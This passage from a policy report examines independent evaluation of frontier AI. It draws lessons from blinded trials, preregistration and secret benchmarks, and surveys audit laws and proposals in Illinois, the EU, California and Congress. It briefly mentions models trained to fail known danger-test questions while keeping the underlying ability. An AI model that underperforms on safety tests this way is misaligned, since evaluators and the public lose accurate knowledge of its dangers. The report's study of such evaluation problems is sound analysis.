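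Suppose half of the patients in a control group fail to recover, and blinded assessors find an odds ratio for failure of 0.80. Then 44% of treated patients fail, a benefit of about six percentage points. Unblinded assessors would find an odds ratio of 0.51 (0.80 × 0.64), which puts failures at 34% and the benefit at 16 points.

In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors gave the same verdict on a median of 78% of patients. But unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients and only 18% fewer in the control groups, so their disagreements favoured the treatment. Reclassifying about 3% of patients in a typical trial would have removed the bias. High overall agreement between a company's graders and outside graders would therefore not rule out bias in the company's favour.

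This design is strong because both sets of assessors judged largely the same patients. But researchers had not assigned assessors to patients at random, and every trial had other differences between the two assessments, such as one assessor examining a wound directly while another saw a photograph. The results also varied greatly, and in six of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones.

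The bias appeared larger for clearly subjective outcomes (a ratio of 0.55) than for moderately subjective ones (0.93), although chance could explain the difference. The bias was not significantly linked to how involved the assessor was in the trial, which Hróbjartsson and colleagues used as a rough measure of preference for a good result. The study therefore shows how knowing which treatment they are judging biases assessors, but not how much a financial stake adds to that bias.

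Blinding would be easy to try in AI evaluation. An evaluator could mix a new model's answers with answers from older and competing models, remove the names, and ask experts which answers would help someone make a weapon. Blinding would add little when a computer can check the outcome, such as whether a model broke into a test server, and it would fail if graders recognised a model by its writing style.

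### Fixing the outcome and publication in advance

A trial that measures many outcomes gives researchers many chances to report a success. If a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes and the drug affects none of them, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit. Researchers can prevent selective reporting by publicly registering a primary outcome before they have the results.

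*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 published from 2000 onwards had been registered, and two (8%) reported a benefit.

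Twelve of the registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Assuming those 12 did not include the two successes, researchers free to choose the outcome afterwards could have claimed a benefit in 14 of the 25 trials (56%), almost exactly the rate before 2000.

But every trial in the study became subject to registration at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Ordinary heart care was also improving, which made it harder for a new treatment to improve on it, and the institute became more directly involved in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin found no evidence that trials had switched from placebos to tougher comparisons, but they say their design cannot show that registration caused the change.

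Companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, and nearly all of those 23 found no benefit. This suggests that a company's support does not always lead to a favourable result when a public body oversees the trial and the outcome to be measured is chosen in advance. The evidence is weaker for trials that companies run themselves.

Registered Reports go further than registration because a journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish the results, whatever they are, before the researchers collect the data. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

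Researchers chose the Registered Reports format themselves, and many used it to repeat earlier experiments whose results they may have doubted, so their hypotheses may have been less likely to be true. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) accounted for some of the differences by matching each of 170 Registered Reports to two ordinary papers. The Registered Reports still supported fewer of their hypotheses, but O'Mahony does not claim that the format was the cause.

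Registration without a journal's promise to publish seems to have less effect in psychology. Researchers compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration, and found positive results for 69% of hypotheses in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, however. One explanation is that a public plan does not stop authors or editors from setting aside a disappointing paper. Another is that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers counted registered hypotheses in the preregistered group and nearly all reported statistical results in the other.

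An AI developer could register the tasks, the amount of elicitation and the threshold for a danger test, and promise to publish the score. But it can first run many tests privately in an afternoon, then register only those whose results it likes. A company can't easily do this with a heart trial, which takes years and hundreds of patients. Registration would work for AI tests only if the developer had to register before it had a model to test, or if someone else held the test.

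### Keeping the questions secret

Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen. Researchers who tested retinal software in the US and London therefore withheld the images and the human grades from the vendors. For language models, researchers can measure the benefit of using unseen questions by comparing the same model's scores on a well-known public test and a new test of similar difficulty.

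For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test, and kept them private. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but many of the leading models did about equally well on both sets. The researchers tested each model on both sets, so differences between models cannot explain the drops. The new problems could have been harder, though the researchers tried to match the difficulty.

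Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested models on mathematics competitions soon after the organisers released the problems. They found strong signs that models had already seen questions from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The best models still did well on difficult new competitions, so they were not relying on memory alone.

A secret test can also clear a developer of suspicion. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 secret. In early 2026, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved five of the 28 and ten of the 20. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, the model should have done better on those. Epoch later found errors in many FrontierMath problems, so the exact counts may be wrong, but they show no sign of an unfair advantage.

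A model may score lower on new questions than on public ones even if its developer didn't cheat, because public questions can leak into training data by accident. In tests for dangerous abilities, a developer could train a model to refuse or fail known questions without removing the underlying ability. New, secret questions might reveal that ability.

Test questions are also difficult to keep secret, because an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's online service sends the questions to the developer's computers. The US retinal study avoided this by running the vendors' software offline. To give evaluators the same protection, an AI company would have to hand over its model's weights or use a secure system that neither side could inspect alone.

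### Carrying the evidence over to AI

The Gujarat reform has the strongest evidence, but it depended on conditions that AI evaluation mostly lacks. The regulator could order a factory to admit an auditor the factory had not chosen. The researchers could assign auditors at random because there were 42 auditing firms in the first year, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The colleges could also use standard methods to measure the same pollutants at the same points as the auditors. AI test scores depend on how testers elicit a model's abilities, so a disagreement between two teams would not show which was biased. Some laws and proposals for AI would create parts of this system.

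There are too few frontier developers to divide into two large groups for an experiment on AI evaluation, but researchers could randomise individual tests. A developer might list 100 planned danger tests and randomly assign half to an outside team with the same budget and access as its own staff, who would run the rest. Other evaluators could then repeat a sample from each half without knowing which team produced which result.

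The table ranks the arrangements by the strength of the evidence that they reduce bias, not by effect size, because the effects are measured on different scales.

| Separation | Study | Effect | Strength of design | What must be true for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment, re-checks and pay for accuracy | Duflo and colleagues | False reports of compliance fell by about 80% | Strong: random assignment, but of the whole package | Somebody can impose an evaluator, and a second team can reliably repeat the test |
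| Blinded assessment | Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Unblinded odds ratios were 36% more favourable | Fairly strong: largely the same patients judged twice, but assessors not randomly assigned | The result requires judgement, and graders cannot recognise the model |
| Secret or new questions | Hugh Zhang and colleagues | Scores up to 8 points lower, with little change for many leading models | Moderate: same models on both tests, with matched but not identical difficulty | The developer cannot see the questions, even during the test |
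| Payment by somebody other than the party being judged | Jiang and colleagues | S&P's ratings rose by a fifth of a category when issuers began to pay | Moderate: before and after, with Moody's for comparison, but accuracy disputed | The new payer has no strong preference, and the evaluator keeps its access |
| Agreement to publish before the results are known | Scheel and colleagues | 44% positive results, compared with 96% in ordinary papers | Weak to moderate: authors chose the format | The developer cannot run the test privately first |
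| Public registration of the main outcome | Kaplan and Irvin | Trials reporting a benefit fell from 57% to 8% | Weak: before and after, with no comparison group, and no clear effect in psychology | As above, and somebody compares the report with the plan |
| Limit on years with one client | Duflo and colleagues | 29% of readings falsely reported as compliant despite the limit | Very weak: no group without the limit | Enough qualified evaluators exist to take turns |

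## Laws and proposals for independent evaluation of AI

Few AI laws go as far as the Gujarat reform. American and European laws that require outside evaluation usually let the developer hire the evaluator, and most proposals to go further have not become law.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the first audits are not due until 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit rule covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

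Each of these companies must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed text that predates the governor's signature, bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the result. But an auditor may still want to be rehired the next year. Even the old Gujarat scheme was stricter in one respect, because it limited how many years in a row an auditor could work for the same factory.

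The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. For security, the company may forbid copying or note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. A more important limit is that the audit mainly covers the company's compliance with rules it wrote itself. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards when a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 55% in the company's own test. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the test and followed the rule. It could issue a clean report even if 60% was a reckless threshold, or if a more determined team would have got the model to 70%.

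Companies may redact the report only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The company makes the first decision about what to remove, and under the engrossed text even the state authorities receive a redacted copy.

Developers still decide whether to release their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the larger penalty is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The Act may help internal evaluators more, because it forbids developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop safety staff from reporting violations.

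TechNet, a technology industry association, objected that the state was asking private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Daily Herald. Lawmakers also had to consider whether enough qualified auditors exist. Didech, a legislator, said small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms can do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

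That is plausible for checking whether staff followed a written procedure, which accounting firms do in many industries. Far fewer organisations can tell whether a hacking test revealed everything a model could do. The shortage may be less of a problem for Illinois than critics fear, but only because its audits check whether developers followed their procedures, which is easier than judging whether the model is safe.

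### Self-assessment and outside testing in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets many developers assess themselves. It has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models. Under Article 43, makers of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's third annex check their own compliance, without an outside body. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can do this only if they fully apply technical standards that the EU recognises. Otherwise they need a "notified body", an outside certifier that a national authority has approved. The maker usually chooses and pays the certifier.

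AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve a notified body. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

A maker that assesses itself keeps all five powers until the product is on sale, when national authorities can investigate it and order it off the market. The Act's preamble gives outside certifiers' limited experience with AI as one reason for self-assessment, which it describes as suitable for at least an initial phase. This is a reasonable argument for delaying outside certification, but certifiers will not gain much experience if the law rarely requires them.

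The EU has a code of practice that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign to show they are complying with the Act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A signatory may skip this step if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the signatory searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The developer still selects and pays the evaluator, so the requirement mainly prevents it from being the only tester.

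The Commission's AI Office also has much stronger powers. Under Article 92, the Commission can have its own staff or experts it appoints evaluate a model, and can demand access to the model. Article 93 lets it require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that refuse. Together these powers can take away the developer's control over who evaluates the model, who pays the evaluator, what is tested and, in part, whether the model is released. But the Commission can evaluate a model only when the developer's information is insufficient or when the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, and by then the model is usually already in use.

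### California, New York and Congress

California and New York require large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Neither state's frontier AI law requires an audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. Developers there lose some control over publication but keep the other four powers.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the scheme voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered people may carry out the audits it covers, which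 assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

A registry can exclude an incompetent or dishonest auditor, but the developer still picks from the list. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it expected them to give California its own separate rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. A company that already pays for outside testing has a reason to want competitors to pay for it too, so OpenAI's support doesn't show that the laws are weak.

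Congress has not passed an audit requirement. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which two Republican representatives, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced on 23 July 2026 with Democratic support. The bill would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached a floor vote (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November, three representatives published an outline for a different AI safety law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

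A federal law could also weaken outside evaluation by replacing state rules with less strict ones. An earlier House proposal, reported in June, would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

### Audits with graded levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They argue that publication alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and most readers could not interpret them. An auditor can study the details in private and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors do.

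They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much an audit relied on the company's word. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for leading companies, requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on what the company says. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4.

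The plan would give the developer much less control over the test, because auditors would define their own measures and could widen an audit when they found something unexpected. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The board and in some cases a regulator would get the full report, while the public might see only a summary. The plan is weakest on payment, where Brundage and colleagues say that alternatives to payment by the audited company urgently need exploration but do not settle on one.

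Brundage and his co-authors have their own conflicts of interest in proposing this. He is a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, a commercial testing company, all of which could get more work if audits became standard. Others worry less about money than that an evaluator who shares the fears of AI safety donors may be too quick to accept an alarming result. Neither financial ties nor shared beliefs show that a particular finding is wrong. A second team with different funders could repeat the most important tests, though this would increase the number of qualified evaluators needed.

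A broader objection is that any evaluation regime can give false assurance, whoever runs it. Tests find only some dangers, and a politician or customer who hears that a model "passed its audit" may not ask what the audit covered. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". Graded levels are meant to reduce this risk, as is their proposal that findings expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which could happen within days of an update.

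These measures would help careful readers more than hurried ones. But abolishing audits would not remove the reassurance, because companies already publish favourable accounts of their own models. The objection is much stronger when a certificate also has legal effects, because a mistaken one could then leave victims without compensation.

### Licensed verifiers that developers hire

Several proposals would give certificates such effects. In the basic design, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to certify developers against them, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay critical of the idea. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this approach "regulatory markets". *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a version proposed by the policy writer Dean Ball, in which developers who opt in gain protection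 from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's approach into model legislation.

Supporters of licensing private verifiers argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules quickly go out of date. They say private verifiers could hire specialists and revise their tests every few months. They add that competition between verifiers would reward better methods, and that the government could withdraw a bad verifier's licence.

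The main objection to licensed private verifiers is that they would compete for developers' business, and a developer may prefer a lenient verifier to a good one. S&P's ratings rose when bond issuers began to pay for them. Shielding verified developers from lawsuits would make leniency even more valuable to them. The threat of losing a licence could hold verifiers to a higher standard, but only if officials can recognise a lenient test. Supporters favour private verifiers partly because officials lack that expertise. A small government team that repeated a random sample of the verifiers' tests would need less expertise than an agency that ran all of them.

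Connecticut's 2026 AI law sets up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it, according to AI Frontiers. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to both the developer and federal officials. That would reduce the developer's control over who learns of a bad result, but the developer would still typically select and pay the verifier.

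### Compulsory insurance in place of verifiers

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money if the harm occurs, so it has a reason to test carefully even though the developer pays the premium. If the law required cover and no insurer would sell it, the developer could not release the model.

Insurers may also care about harms that developers neglect. A blog post from the Institute for Law and AI uses the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours. The owner has no financial reason to count that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street does, because it would have to pay for every house that burned.

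Critics doubt that insurers know enough to play this role. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers often can't see which models a customer uses or whether the safeguards the customer claims actually exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Some insurers are trying to leave the market. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

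These difficulties mostly concern the many businesses that use AI. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and an insurer could refuse to cover them unless they gave it access to their records. The insurer would still have to hire evaluators from the same small pool as everyone else. The advantage of insurance is that somebody with money at risk would choose them. However, an insurer has no obvious reason to publish what it finds.

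Insurance works worst for the largest harms. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, an expected loss of $50 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has an expected loss of $1 million a year. A $5 million safeguard that halves the risk would save society $25 million a year but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer has little reason to insist on it.

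Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure the largest risks and charge each developer according to the danger it creates. A government can pay far larger claims than a private insurer. But Trout concedes that this argument fails for existential risks, because no government could pay for those either.

### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, usually in the developer's offices. They could question staff, follow up on unexpected findings and inspect the systems that monitor AI agents. Regulators already inspect nuclear plants, banks and meat processors on site.

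Having evaluators work on site also helps answer one of the developers' better objections to outside testing, that it could put model weights at risk. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards, so a developer has good reason not to send them to an evaluator. The developer can supervise work done in its own building and control what leaves. On-site evaluators may, however, come across trade secrets unrelated to their task. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends vetting evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and restricting when they can move to a competitor.

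It also recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The evaluators would decide the final text, and the developer could redact only sensitive information. Serious problems would be reported to the company's board or another oversight body, and to the government if the company failed to act. These terms would remove most of the developer's control over publication and much of its control over the test.

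The developer would still decide whom to invite. Evaluators who work alongside staff for months may also come to see problems as the staff do, or avoid criticism that could end the arrangement. METR has described how concern for good relations influenced what it wrote. Rotating the evaluators might help, although each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised evaluators access similar to that of employees. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. Each company can still interpret its promise narrowly or withdraw it.

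On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would require large frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators assigned by the state instead of choosing their own. The state could also issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident or disclose information about it, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill resembles the assignment of auditors in Gujarat more closely than any other current US proposal does, but the legislature has not yet considered it.

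### A standards body for the industry

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is one model for a body that would set standards across the AI industry. It is a private organisation that US brokerage firms must join and pay for. It writes rules, inspects its members and can expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency. An equivalent for AI could draw on the companies' expertise, collect fees from every member and change its rules faster than a legislature can change the law.

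The difficulty is that the companies would be paying for their own regulator. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually offend one of them without much risk. A body with only five or six large members would depend heavily on each, and the members might agree on rules that suited them all.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a body similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB regulates auditors rather than the companies they audit. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

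Such a body could inspect a sample of audits and punish auditors whose work was careless or lenient, even if the developer had been happy with it. Developers would still hire and pay their auditors, as listed companies do under the PCAOB.

### Testing by government institutes

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, and it can consult officials with classified knowledge of weapons, which a private evaluator usually can't. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, already test frontier models, mostly by agreement with the companies. The developer can still limit the institute's access to a model and decide whether to release it, unless another law gives the government control over those decisions.

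Governments also have their own interests, since they want domestic companies to succeed and are often customers. While California was writing its audit laws, its agencies were gaining access to Anthropic's Claude, according to StateScoop. A government may also be reluctant to disclose a danger that it hopes to exploit or that its own use of AI has created. The engrossed Illinois bill, for example, excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

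A change of government can also change what an institute tests or how alarming its leaders want the results to be. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly to avoid depending entirely on governments' expertise, capacity and speed. But only a government can force an unwilling developer to admit an evaluator, so an arrangement that removes the developer's choice will need government authority even if private evaluators do the testing.

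### What each arrangement would leave to the developer

An asterisk in the table marks a feature of the Gujarat reform. Researchers tested the reform's four changes only together, and none of the arrangements below includes all four.

| Arrangement | Choosing the evaluator | Paying it | Controlling the test | Controlling publication | Deciding on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** (audits from 2028) | Keeps, with a ban on financial ties | Keeps, but the fee can't depend on the result | Shares: the auditor checks the company's own rules | Shares: must publish, with redactions | Keeps |
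| **EU self-assessment of high-risk systems** | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps, until authorities intervene |
| **EU code of practice** | Keeps | Keeps | Shares | Mostly keeps | Keeps |
| **Evaluation by the European Commission** | Loses* | Loses* | Loses | Mostly loses | Shares: the Commission can require withdrawal |
| **California SB 813** (voluntary) | Keeps | Keeps | Mostly keeps | Mostly keeps | Keeps |
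| **Graded audits** | Shares | Keeps, until someone finds an alternative | Mostly loses | Shares | Keeps |
| **Licensed verifiers** (FRONTIER Act) | Keeps, from a licensed list | Keeps | Shares | Shares: verifiers report to federal officials | Keeps |
| **Compulsory insurance** | Chooses the insurer, which chooses the evaluator | Pays premiums | Mostly loses | Keeps | Shares: needs cover |
| **Embedded evaluators by invitation** | Keeps | Depends on the agreement | Shares | Mostly loses, under the recommended terms | Keeps |
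| **Embedded evaluators under California AB 1** (introduced) | Loses* | Not settled | Shares | Shares: the state can order disclosure | Keeps, except in emergencies |
| **Oversight body for auditors** | Keeps, from an accredited list | Keeps | Shares: the body re-checks audits* | Shares | Keeps |
| **Government institutes by agreement** | Shares: can refuse access | Loses* | Shares | Shares | Keeps |
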